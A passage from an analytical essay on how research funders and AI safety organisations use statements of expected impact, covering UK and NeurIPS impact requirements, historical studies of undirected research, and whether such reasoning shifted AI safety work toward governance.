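Honest plans did not necessarily achieve much either. *Pathways to excellence in public engagement* (Holliman, 2018) summarised a review that Holliman had led for the Science and Technology Facilities Council, one of the research councils. The council's panels assessed the plans inconsistently, and applicants were unsure what counted as acceptable. Applicants rarely asked for money to carry out their plans, because panels prioritised what they considered real research. The review also found little sign that anyone actively managed the plans once the grant had started, so an applicant could promise workshops for industry without budgeting for them or having to explain later why they didn't happen.

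Recio-Saucedo, Meadmore and Ribeiro, in *Narrator*, examined 36 applications made to the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research between 2018 and 2020, along with reviews and committee feedback, and interviewed eight people. Every impact plan covered scientific outputs such as publications and conference talks, but some had no way of engaging the people who might use the findings, even though those users are often obvious in health research. None of the feedback on full applications in the sample pointed out a weakness in an impact plan. Some interviewees thought the plan shouldn't influence the funding decision at all. Recio-Saucedo and colleagues still considered the plans valuable, partly because funders could use them to monitor projects, but they did not test whether the forecasts came true.

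UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which by then oversaw the research councils, dropped Pathways to Impact for applications from 1 March 2020. Research Professional News' *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact* dates the decision to December 2019 and describes it as part of a drive against bureaucracy. The UK government's *Boost for UK science with unlimited visa offer* gave a different reason, calling the impact plans an unnecessary requirement to "precisely forecast the long-term benefits of projects with unpredictable results". According to Laegran's summary in *UKRI*, UKRI's own explanation was that after ten years impact had become a core consideration throughout the application.

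These explanations are hard to reconcile. If nobody can forecast the benefits, applicants should not have to forecast them elsewhere in the application, yet UKRI still expected them to discuss impact in their main case for funding, with no extra pages. Neither explanation is evidence about whether the plans had worked. Research Professional News' *The Government wants to make applications easier* also objects that the government misdescribed the requirement. That seems fair, since the two-page plan was mainly about what applicants would do to make their research useful.

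Outside opinion was split. Graeme Reid, a science policy professor quoted in Morgan's *Reforms put science at heart of UK's post-Brexit policy agenda*, was glad to see the end of "unsubstantiated speculation" about outcomes. In *Removing pathways to impact could see research lose its way*, Fransman (2020) feared that researchers would think less about the process and politics of research. Two years later, UKRI (2022) was surveying applicants because they regularly asked how to address impact now, but it did not intend to bring the form back. In its strategy for 2026 to 2031, UKRI reserves half its budget for high-growth sectors with "more immediate outcomes", so it now makes more of the choice itself, much as Open Philanthropy did when it published its own threat models.

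The US National Science Foundation has judged proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their intellectual merit since 1997. Applicants can meet the criterion with benefits to society or to science itself, including teaching and training. *Realizing Societal Benefit from Academic Research* (Roberts 2009) examined the public abstracts of successful proposals and found that 43 percent of researchers mentioned potential benefits to society. These researchers were no more likely than the others to propose a step that would lead to such benefits, sharing their results with people who could use them. Abstracts are short, so some full proposals may have included that step.

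The incentive to exaggerate also exists in AI safety, and may be stronger there because some funders put theory of change first among their criteria. It is less clear that poor follow-up is also a problem, because a small fund with a single goal can call an applicant and ask what happened to the plan. That is much harder for a national agency with thousands of grants in every subject. Some AI safety funders also accept a vague case for impact from researchers they trust, who therefore have less need to invent a use for their work.

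### Impact statements at a machine learning conference

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. It said that it would not reject a paper solely because of the statement, and that researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences.

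Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, for example by stating "Not applicable", with a rate of 25 percent for theory papers and 2 percent for applications papers. Ashurst and colleagues also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on their statement. But a few authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

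*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 of the statements. Some authors copied the sentence the conference had suggested for work with no foreseeable consequences. Efficiency was the most common impact counted, appearing in 30 percent of statements, and authors often did not explain how a more efficient method would affect anyone. Researchers disagreed about whether theoretical work has consequences at all. In 27 statements they indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical, while in another 30 they described possible or indirect effects of such work.

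NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The new checklist included a question about negative impacts, which authors could discuss anywhere in the paper. Discussion in the main paper now counted towards the page limit, which the conference raised by one page to make room.

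This change allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found a discussion of societal impact in 32.9 percent of the 2021 papers. About 90 percent had attempted one the year before. The researchers searched for key phrases, so they may have missed a few discussions, and the 2021 question was narrower. Even so, most authors apparently stopped writing about impact once they no longer had to. In a sample of 231 papers that discussed it, 11 percent proposed a way to reduce a harm and about 2 percent had put one into practice.

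*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), which Dafoe co-wrote, had offered the simple explanation that authors who have to choose between improving the paper and improving the impact statement will probably choose the paper, especially if the statement hardly affects acceptance. The requirement has since become lighter. According to the checklist in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), a paper on nuclear fusion, authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a sentence or two, and "no" is not generally a reason for rejection.

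Letting researchers opt out easily encourages box-ticking, but it also lets them be honest. According to the checklist's guidelines, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, many papers will be foundational and not tied to particular applications, but authors should point out a harm if there is a "direct path" to it. A theorist at NeurIPS can therefore admit to seeing no application without risking much, unlike a British grant applicant in 2015.

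All these authors had finished their research before they wrote about its impact, so the statement could hardly affect what they studied. A later study came closer to measuring changes in the research itself. At ICLR, another machine learning conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) compared 446 flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn with the versions the authors later made public.

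| Change related to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The 17 percent could understate the flags' influence, because the sample excludes authors who abandoned a project, or overstate it, because some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The researchers recommend an ethics review before the main work begins.

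AI safety funders usually ask about impact before the work begins, when an applicant can still change the plan. The conference results therefore probably understate the effect a question on a grant form could have. They are more relevant to the X-Risk Sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in for finished papers.

### Tracing weapons and inventions backward

Another way to judge whether researchers should have to name a use for their work is to trace something useful back to its origins. Two American studies did this in the 1960s and reached opposite conclusions about *undirected* research, which scientists do to understand something rather than to meet a practical need.

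The Defense Department used Project Hindsight to find out what it had gained from its research spending since the Second World War. Teams of scientists and engineers traced the history of 20 weapons systems, including missiles and a transport aircraft, and the project's first report appeared in 1966. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson (1967) reported in *Project Hindsight* that the teams had identified 710 "events", or advances in science or technology that contributed to the systems. The teams classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Nearly all the science had been directed at a military or commercial need, and only 0.3 percent of all events, about two of the 710, came from undirected research.

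The National Science Foundation, which pays for much undirected research, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, examined the histories of five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials used in electronics) and matrix isolation (a chemical technique). Of about 340 events in those histories, 70 percent were undirected research, 20 percent were research with a practical mission, and 10 percent were development.

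Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. The Hindsight teams mostly went back about 20 years. The TRACES researchers went back 50 years or more, and found that undirected research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Suppose an invention depends on seven undirected projects from 25 to 40 years earlier and three directed projects from the last 15 years. A team that looks back 20 years will find only the three directed projects, while a team that looks back 50 years will find all ten and report that 70 percent were undirected.

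The teams also counted different things. Hindsight compared each weapon with an earlier one and looked for the advances that made the new one better, so physics that both weapons relied on did not count. The TRACES researchers looked for the research that an innovation had depended on, which included this older science. Sherwin and Isenson accepted that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more. Their result was about what had recently improved weapons, but many readers took it as a judgment on basic science.

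Each study's findings suited its sponsor, and the choice of cases may have contributed. One study examined weapons, which are built to meet a military need, and the other examined five hand-picked innovations, which may not represent technology in general. Both teams also started from successes and left out research that led nowhere. If undirected research supplied seven out of ten events but used nine-tenths of the money, directed research would produce almost four times as many events per dollar, despite producing fewer in total.

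Neither percentage measures how much valuable work had a use nobody could have predicted. "Undirected" describes why the scientists did the research, and a scientist who works out of curiosity may still be able to guess its uses. Engineers on a directed project may also produce something that turns out to be useful for another purpose.

For AI safety, the timing may matter more than the percentages. TRACES found that about 90 percent of the undirected research was complete ten years before the innovation appeared. A funder who expects the most important decisions about AI within a decade could use this finding to argue against starting much new undirected work, even though the study's sponsor wanted to defend such research. But AI research moves much faster than the development of the electron microscope did, and a curiosity-driven result can affect a company's models within months, so the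 funder would have to judge how much the old delays still apply.

### Whether reviewers can tell what will be used

A funder that doesn't ask applicants how their research will be used could let reviewers choose the best research and hope that uses follow. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested a version of this in *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), using more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. After adjusting for applicants' earlier records and institutions, they found that a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents that built on the work. Reviewers could therefore tell something about later use that the applicant's reputation did not already show.

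Peer review scores were much worse at separating strong applications from each other. *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data for only the grants with scores in the best 20 percent, and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly within that group. A funder with little money makes most of its difficult choices in this range.

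Reviewers scored whole applications, so neither study shows whether they can tell a sound account of future use from a fanciful one. Patents and citations are also poor measures of whether research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Medical reviewers have seen many earlier treatments succeed or fail. AI safety reviewers have no comparable record to learn from, so they are probably worse at predicting outcomes, though nobody has measured this.

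In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat linked grants from the same agency to later patents. About 10 percent of grants led directly to a patent, but 30 percent produced articles that a later patent cited. They found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and whether patents cited its results. At least in medicine, a funder who rejected basic projects for lacking an application would have lost many that proved useful.

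This evidence doesn't establish what fixed share of its budget an AI safety funder should reserve for work with no known use. Hindsight and TRACES would suggest anything from almost none to most of it, depending on how many years the funder is willing to wait. The British experience does suggest letting applicants say "I don't know who would use this yet" without automatically losing the grant. When applicants do name a user, the funder could pay for the work of reaching that user and ask a year later whether the applicants did so.

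## Did the practice move people towards governance work?

The studies of science funders mostly measured what researchers wrote about impact, not whether they changed what they worked on. People in AI safety sometimes credit theories of impact with a larger effect, moving researchers and money from technical work into governance. This could be wrong if careful reasoning about impact doesn't favour governance, or if it does but people moved for other reasons, of which there were many after 2022.

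### The adoption argument

Suppose researchers invent a reliable way to stop AI systems from deceiving people. The usual case for governance starts from what has to happen next:

1. The invention lowers the risk only if the companies that build dangerous systems use it.
2. Whether they use it depends on what it costs them and what their competitors do.
3. So every successful chain includes a step where companies have good enough reasons to use the invention, and someone should work on those reasons through laws, company policies or agreements between rivals.

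80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gave nine reasons for ranking governance careers above technical safety research. One was that even after a breakthrough on misalignment, the world would probably need policies to make sure companies applied it consistently.

The first premise has exceptions. A demonstration that a model deceives its developers can change a minister's mind even if no company adopts anything. But the premise is true almost by definition for methods of building safer models.

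The second premise is also true, but it doesn't follow that someone has to work on incentives. Companies adopted preference learning without any law requiring it because it made their products better. Incentives need attention when a safety method is costly, and engineers can sometimes fix that by making it cheaper. If five companies must all use a method and each independently has an 80 percent chance of doing so, the chance that all five use it is about 33 percent. A regulation that raised each company's chance to 95 percent would raise the chance that all five use it to about 77 percent, but so would a technical improvement that made each company just as likely to use it.

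The conclusion is weaker than it looks because a step can appear in every chain without being the best place for the next person to work. If a method has a 20 percent chance of working and a 60 percent chance of adoption once it works, the chain has a 12 percent chance of success. Raising the method's chance of working by ten percentage points would increase that to 18 percent, while raising the chance of adoption by ten points would increase it to only 14 percent. If the two starting figures were swapped, work on adoption would bring the larger gain. People who accept the whole argument can therefore disagree about where to work if they disagree about which step is weaker.

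### Segerie's coordination threshold

Technical work also seems to be part of every successful chain, so the adoption argument alone doesn't set governance apart. A claim in Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's critique of interpretability would. He wrote that "There is a level of coordination above which we don't die", and that interpretability has no such threshold. If every country agreed not to build the most dangerous systems and kept its word, nobody would need a way to align them. With perfect interpretability but no agreement, a careless company could still ignore what its tools revealed. Segerie compared this to atomic bombs, which scientists fully understand but which have still led to several close calls. When he later reviewed his claims, he was more than 90 percent confident in this one.

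This is probably true, but the comparison is uneven. Enough coordination to prevent catastrophe means that everyone who matters behaves as required, so success is close to guaranteed by definition, whereas interpretability is one research field. Alignment would have a threshold too if we defined it as generously, to mean that every AI system anyone built was safe for humanity. Segerie acknowledged that a version of his argument applies to alignment in general. Rohin Shah replied that Segerie seemed to be aiming for an indefinite or very long pause in AI progress, and should have presented the post as a case against almost all alignment work.

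The fact that a threshold exists also doesn't show how likely it is to be reached. Suppose a campaign has a one in a thousand chance of securing an agreement that removes the risk entirely, while a technical project has a one in a hundred chance of halving it. The technical project then lowers the expected risk five times as much. A pause might also only postpone the technical problem. Segerie proposed waiting a couple of decades and then reconsidering, but someone would then have to judge whether alignment methods were good enough to proceed.

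### Why governance needs technical work too

Governments can't enforce a limit on training powerful models unless inspectors can detect violations. Critch, writing about governance demand, argued that lawmakers are reluctant to require a safety test that nobody has invented. Segerie's recommendations included a good deal of technical work for governance, such as benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and definitions precise enough for regulators to use. The first of 80,000 Hours' nine reasons was growing enthusiasm among experts for "technical AI governance", the use of technical expertise to shape policy. 80,000 Hours also called the boundary between technical work and governance blurry.

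Theory-of-impact analysis can also make governance work look less promising. In late 2020, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that staff often could not tell whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

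Muehlhauser used two imaginary grants of $1 million to show how much the risk of harm matters. One has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so it is worth 40 units on average. The other has the same chance of success but also a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, so it is worth only 20. Muehlhauser had met doubts about whether a grant might do harm more often in governance than in technical alignment. In response, the funder paid for research into which goals would help, and for training people who could act once the answers were clearer.

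A theory of impact therefore favours governance work when the analyst thinks adoption is the weaker step and knows which policies would strengthen it. Many people in AI safety think adoption is the weaker step. Knowing which policies would strengthen it is harder, and someone who doesn't know has better reason to support field-building than a particular law.

### Careers and grants before ChatGPT

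Some of the movement started early. In September 2018, 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths* listed ten priority paths, with AI policy and strategy first and technical safety research second, although it did not say that the order was a ranking. It advised readers to use backward chaining by choosing the most pressing problems, finding the main bottlenecks in each, and looking for careers that would relieve them. The organisation later ranked technical research first, then swapped the two in August 2024.

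80,000 Hours was already reasoning backward from problems in 2018, so a new method can't explain the change in 2024. Most of its nine reasons were about changes in the world. It noted that governance had many more jobs, governments were readier to act and companies were lobbying against regulation. It also noted that technically skilled people were already choosing governance, so its advice partly followed a shift that had begun without it. The advice may then have made the shift larger.

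80,000 Hours' more recent list, *Top career paths*, marks six paths as a "key bottleneck", including technical governance and US electoral politics. Technical safety research is not marked, but neither are AI policy research, AI safety advocacy or AI policy work in the US government. 80,000 Hours therefore seems to favour particular gaps rather than governance as a whole.

Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants also increased before ChatGPT. By Muehlhauser's rough classification, it made one grant almost entirely for AI governance in 2016, three in 2017, three in 2018, one in 2019 and fourteen in 2020. But the number of grants is a poor measure of the money given, since the only one in 2019 provided $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy also warned that its governance spending varied greatly from year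 to year, depending on staff time and available opportunities.

There is some evidence that theories of impact influenced these grants. Muehlhauser wrote that the funder's priorities overlapped with those in Dafoe's 2020 essay. He began with a chain of events that had inspired the funder's work. In 1991, two foundations paid for a task force on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Its experts briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. By 2013, the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

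Open Philanthropy had been funding Dafoe since 2017, three years before he published his theory of impact. The essay can't have caused those early grants, though similar reasoning in private might have. Open Philanthropy later gave the Centre for the Governance of AI about $2.5 million for two years of work, partly to develop new talent. That grant fits the essay's field-building model, but it also fits what the funder was already doing.

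### Two changes of direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, changed its focus more sharply. From 2013 to 2020 it concentrated on alignment research. In December 2020 its leaders reported that the research push they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and they spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 they put policy and communications ahead of research.

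MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI. The hope came from the public response to its warnings. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was *TIME* magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

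MIRI compared paths to impact and judged that its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. It made little use of the adoption argument. Its leaders doubted that anyone would have a good alignment method in time, so they wanted governments to give researchers more time.

In a dissenting note in the same announcement, another member of MIRI accepted a short-term push on policy but thought that MIRI's comparative advantage was still research, and wanted more technical work on safety standards that regulators could use. They also expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation over the next one to three years. Two people in one small organisation could therefore follow the same practice and recommend different work.

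Part of what the dissenter wanted did happen. In late 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team said in reply to a forum question from Roko that the organization had a new Technical Governance Team and did much less alignment research than before.

Segerie's case is the clearest link between a written analysis and a change of work. In August 2023 he published his critique, which recommended technical work for governance and efforts to slow AI through a stronger safety culture. He then co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) to pursue that agenda. In a later review, he wrote that he was proud to have pivoted and very confident that his new work reduced risk much more than his old work had. The critique came before the move, as we would expect if the reasoning mattered, but it also came nine months after the release of ChatGPT, which may have influenced him too. One case also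 doesn't show how many others changed direction for the same reason.

### What the headcounts show

Rough estimates for 2022 put about 300 full-time staff in technical AI safety and about 100 in non-technical work, which includes governance, advocacy and forecasting. The most recent full count, from September 2025, covers organisations known for AI safety. Splitting it by when each organisation was founded gives the last two rows below. (They treat MIRI's policy work as a new organisation.)

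| | Technical staff | Non-technical staff | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 estimate | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 2025 count | 620 | 489 | 56% |
| Organisations founded before 2023 | 377 | 294 | 56% |
| Organisations founded since 2023 | 243 | 195 | 55% |

The first two rows show technical staff doubling and non-technical staff growing almost fivefold, but they probably overstate the shift. The 2022 estimate probably missed many people, since it implies that the older organisations nearly tripled their non-technical staff in three years. The 2025 count is also too high in places. It includes 25 people from one university centre, although a member of that centre thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

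The last two rows avoid some of these problems because they come from a single count. If founders had turned away from technical work after 2022, the newer organisations should have a smaller share of technical staff than the older ones, but the shares are almost the same. This test is crude because people at older organisations may have changed what they do, but it doesn't support the idea of a large shift among founders.

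The count also leaves out most people who do alignment work inside AI companies. It includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, but Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people, mostly in companies, work on iterative alignment alone. Adding 500 people to the technical total would raise the technical share in 2025 to about 70 percent. Nobody has a comparable figure for companies in 2022, so the technical share could have risen or fallen since then.

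Training programs still focus mainly on technical work. AI safety research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while governance and policy fellowships probably produce several hundred a year. Newcomers' preferences may be part of the reason. In 2023, Segerie reported that one organisation's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. When MIRI announced its change of strategy, a forum commenter predicted that the change would win MIRI little political influence but put people off technical research. Any such effect was too small to stop the field from growing.

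### Other reasons to move

Public attention after ChatGPT is the most obvious rival explanation. *Advanced AI Governance* attributes the rise of its field to improving AI systems, which made the global stakes clearer. Of the 195 non-technical staff at newer organisations, 85 work for bodies that the British, American and European authorities set up in 2023 and 2024, and people could apply for those jobs without a theory of impact. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, and many of them had probably never filled in an AI safety funder's form. But ChatGPT can't explain why 80,000 Hours put policy first on its 2018 list or why Open Philanthropy made fourteen governance grants in 2020, because it was not released until late 2022.

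Pessimism about alignment was not enough by itself to turn MIRI towards policy, and seems to have mattered mainly in combination with the new opportunity presented by the public response in 2023. MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their main research program by the end of 2020, but they still thought a technical solution more likely than an effective international agreement. They changed their minds after the public response, when their hopes for research had also fallen further.

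The effect of shorter forecasts is harder to assess because they can support either research or governance work. In an autumn 2023 poll, most MIRI researchers gave a date for artificial general intelligence, and the median was nine years away. That leaves little time for basic research, but treaties and new agencies also take a long time to set up. When 80,000 Hours later narrowed its focus to AI, it named different expectations about timelines as a reason some people might disagree, but its new focus was AI as a whole rather than governance.

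The growth of technical jobs inside companies may have pushed outsiders towards governance. If companies pay for alignment research anyway, a donor may achieve more by funding something they won't pay for. The more companies spent, the stronger this effect would have been. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If so, companies employed too few people to have taken over the technical field.

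By 2026, donors who supported AI regulation also faced opposition from Leading the Future, a political action committee that raises money to influence elections. It had started with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI executive to discourage AI regulation. But in October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that committees favouring AI safety had become a major funding force. A donor who supports regulation can see the need to counter such a campaign without analysing any research agenda.

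Theories of impact could have played a role under any of these explanations. A person who reasons about impact ought to change plans when governments become more receptive, and MIRI did. The practice may have helped such people notice the opening sooner or choose technical governance over general advocacy. The record supports the modest claim that some influential people used this reasoning to justify moving, and that events largely determined when they moved. It does not show how many would otherwise have stayed in technical work, or that governance work grew at the expense of technical research.

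Funders could settle part of this by publishing their annual spending on each kind of work since 2015, because the number of grants is a poor measure of spending. 80,000 Hours could compare what people wrote when they first asked for career advice with what they did later. Reasons people recorded before a move are better evidence than explanations they give years afterward.

A fellowship with both technical and governance places could also run an experiment in which a random half of applicants write a theory of impact before choosing between the two, and the other half write one afterward. With 200 applicants in each half, a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the share choosing governance would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. The experiment would measure only the effect of a single exercise. People who have spent years in a community where everyone asks how research would change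 outcomes might respond differently, or might have chosen before they applied.

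## Does the method favour what is easy to explain?

Even if theories of impact moved few people from technical research to governance, they may have changed the work people do within each field. Critics say they favour *legible* work, which outsiders can easily describe, justify and check. On this view, a project with a short path to a named decision-maker scores well, whatever its worth, because reviewers can follow the path.

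A short, clear path is also an advantage. A researcher who knows which engineer would run a new test is more likely to get it run than one who hopes somebody will. So the critics have to show that reviewers give easily explained projects more credit than this advantage deserves.

### How good work could score badly

A chain with missing steps looks stronger than it is, which can put careful applicants at a disadvantage. An applicant who lists every official who would have to agree to a treaty gives reviewers more reasons to refuse, and may score lower than one who leaves those steps out.

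Reviewers may also give no weight to benefits that nobody can describe. Suppose a tool for complying with regulations is worth 10 units, all of it from benefits its developers can explain. A piece of basic theory is worth 20, but only 4 come from uses anyone can name today. A reviewer who adds up the described benefits will prefer the tool by 10 to 4. In the 2020 discussion of diagrams, Aird said one benefit was that an organisation might notice that a fascinating line of research had no clear path to its goals, and give it lower priority. That is the right decision if no path exists, but there may be one that nobody has found yet.

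Applicants adapt to what reviewers reward. Max Daniel, who wanted organisations to publish their plans, expected the objection that publishing encourages plans that sound defensible over useful ones. He agreed that this happens but thought organisations could largely prevent it. However, some British academics embellished their impact statements, which suggests that it can be hard to prevent when money depends on what applicants write.

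A team can also start to pursue an intermediate goal in place of the final one. If it wants ten companies to use its tool, it may start removing whatever makes companies hesitate, including the parts that find problems. Google DeepMind saw this danger in its own proxy tasks and advised researchers to keep asking how a task could diverge from what they care about.

In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth described how such pressures might shape a whole field. *The Field of AI Alignment* imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob picks an easier problem and produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Bob's progress is much easier to measure than its effect on humanity's survival. Wentworth called the result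 "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

Alice and Bob are invented, and Wentworth didn't try to prove that most researchers resemble Bob. A reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because people should work where they can make progress. Wentworth's complaint also isn't really about theories of impact, since someone who worked backward from the catastrophe might have noticed that Bob's results didn't bear on the main obstacle. Wentworth wanted more people to work directly on that obstacle, whereas the best-known critic of backward chaining thinks researchers already do too much backward chaining.

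### Breakthroughs whose uses nobody could name

In an August 2023 comment on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's critique of interpretability, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked readers to imagine listing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo justifying astronomy by its practical value. Ngo thought alignment researchers spent too much effort working back from the outcomes they wanted, and too little looking for investigations that give useful feedback and help people understand the world. He thought most machine learning researchers had the opposite fault.

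Ngo had his own theory of impact. He thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and that understanding what happens inside AI would let people make it safe by design. This theory has two very long steps and no specified user, so his objection is mainly about how much detail a researcher should need before starting. Segerie later moved some way towards Ngo's position. In his review of the critique, he wrote that understanding models has value he had been dismissing, and that he had more sympathy for exploratory work whose uses might appear later.

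Ngo returned to the subject in December 2025, when Nanda's team announced its change of direction. He wrote that reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years "itself steers people away from making important scientific contributions." Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories.

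He then extended the complaint to parts of the field that he thought had stopped trying to solve misalignment. His examples included capability evaluations, alarming demonstrations, forecasting, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety. He wrote that most of the field was optimising for a persuasive memo to politicians.

Rohin Shah replied that many people simply believe they can reduce risk substantially through what Ngo had called "marginalist" work. In Shah's view, the vast majority of progress in the world comes about that way, so anyone who thinks it could succeed should lean towards it. Ngo conceded that the word had confused two things, and separated three kinds of work:

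- *Persuasion* pays off mainly through politics, such as a demonstration meant to alarm lawmakers.
- *Engineering* tries to make models safer with methods that may work without anyone fully knowing why. Most of Shah's examples, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, belong here.
- *Science* could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeds, people will know in advance that a system is safe.

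This narrowed the dispute. Ngo's list consisted of persuasion and Shah was defending engineering, so they had partly been arguing about different work. Shah maintained his claim about progress as applied to engineering, but noted that Ngo's category includes much of what most people call science.

Ngo and Shah still disagreed about whether engineering helps on balance. Ngo said that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He could not tell whether preference learning, evaluations or almost all governance work did good or harm. Shah accepted at least a 10 percent chance that any given part of the field makes things worse, but expected the field as a whole to reduce risk substantially. He also found Ngo's position odd, because Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50 percent. Shah argued that if the outcome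 could go either way, many modest improvements should be able to change it.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports Shah by arguing that no single brilliant insight will make AI safe, and that safety will take several layers of defence and a lot of infrastructure. This seems a reasonable description of how engineers make other complex systems safe. The argument doesn't refute Ngo, because one of the layers could depend on a discovery that nobody has made.

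### Counting the failures

All of Ngo's historical examples are successes. Galileo is also a weaker example than he seems, because he named practical uses for his work. He presented his telescope to the Venetian government as a way to spot ships early, and later proposed using Jupiter's moons as a clock for finding longitude at sea. Newton is a better example, but he also spent decades on alchemy, which was just as driven by curiosity and led nowhere. Neither Ngo nor his critics counted the curiosity-driven projects that failed, and without that count, famous successes can't show that curiosity is a good bet. Hindsight and TRACES also lack a count of failed projects.

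Some AI findings have had unplanned uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites a 2013 method for showing what an image classifier responds to, which its inventors used to build a better classifier. But this use made AI more capable, which a safety funder may not want. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptocurrency, suggested in reply to Ngo that open-ended curiosity had driven most AI progress until recently, and so had helped create the danger. A reviewer who gives research credit for benefits nobody can foresee should also allow for harms nobody can foresee.

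Recent interpretability projects provide an example for each side. At Anthropic, researchers working with Jack Lindsey's team began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two without a clear goal. They then found an internal direction that seemed to represent the model's usual helpful character, which let them test whether strengthening it made the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's two-week limit, strictly applied, might have ended the project. The Google DeepMind team's own long and disappointing work on sparse autoencoders is an example for the other side.

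The team accepted that undirected work might produce the most important insights, and wanted some of the field to do it. But they thought there was already too much of it relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most. If so, a method that favours work that is easy to explain partly corrects for researchers' tastes, and a funder needs to know whether the method's bias or the researchers' bias is stronger.

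A deadline can make focused research more valuable than exploratory research, even if exploratory research would produce more value in the long run. Suppose 100 exploratory projects produce two breakthroughs worth 100 units each, and 100 focused projects produce 30 useful results worth 3 units each. The exploratory total is 200, and the focused total is 90. Now suppose each breakthrough is equally likely to become useful at any time in the next 50 years, but only results from the next ten years count. The exploratory total falls to 40 on average, while the focused total stays at 90 because those projects finish sooner. If the breakthroughs became useful within 20 years instead of 50, the exploratory total would average 100, again more than the focused total.

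Fifty years is not an extreme figure. Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831, and Thomas Edison's first commercial power station in New York opened in 1882. Nobody knows whether the deepest questions about AI will take less time. *Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that protecting the welfare of AI systems may require a good understanding of consciousness, and that some such problems can't be solved without pausing AI development for decades. With a pause like this, people can sometimes extend the deadline instead of dropping research that won't meet it.

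### When solving a known problem does harm

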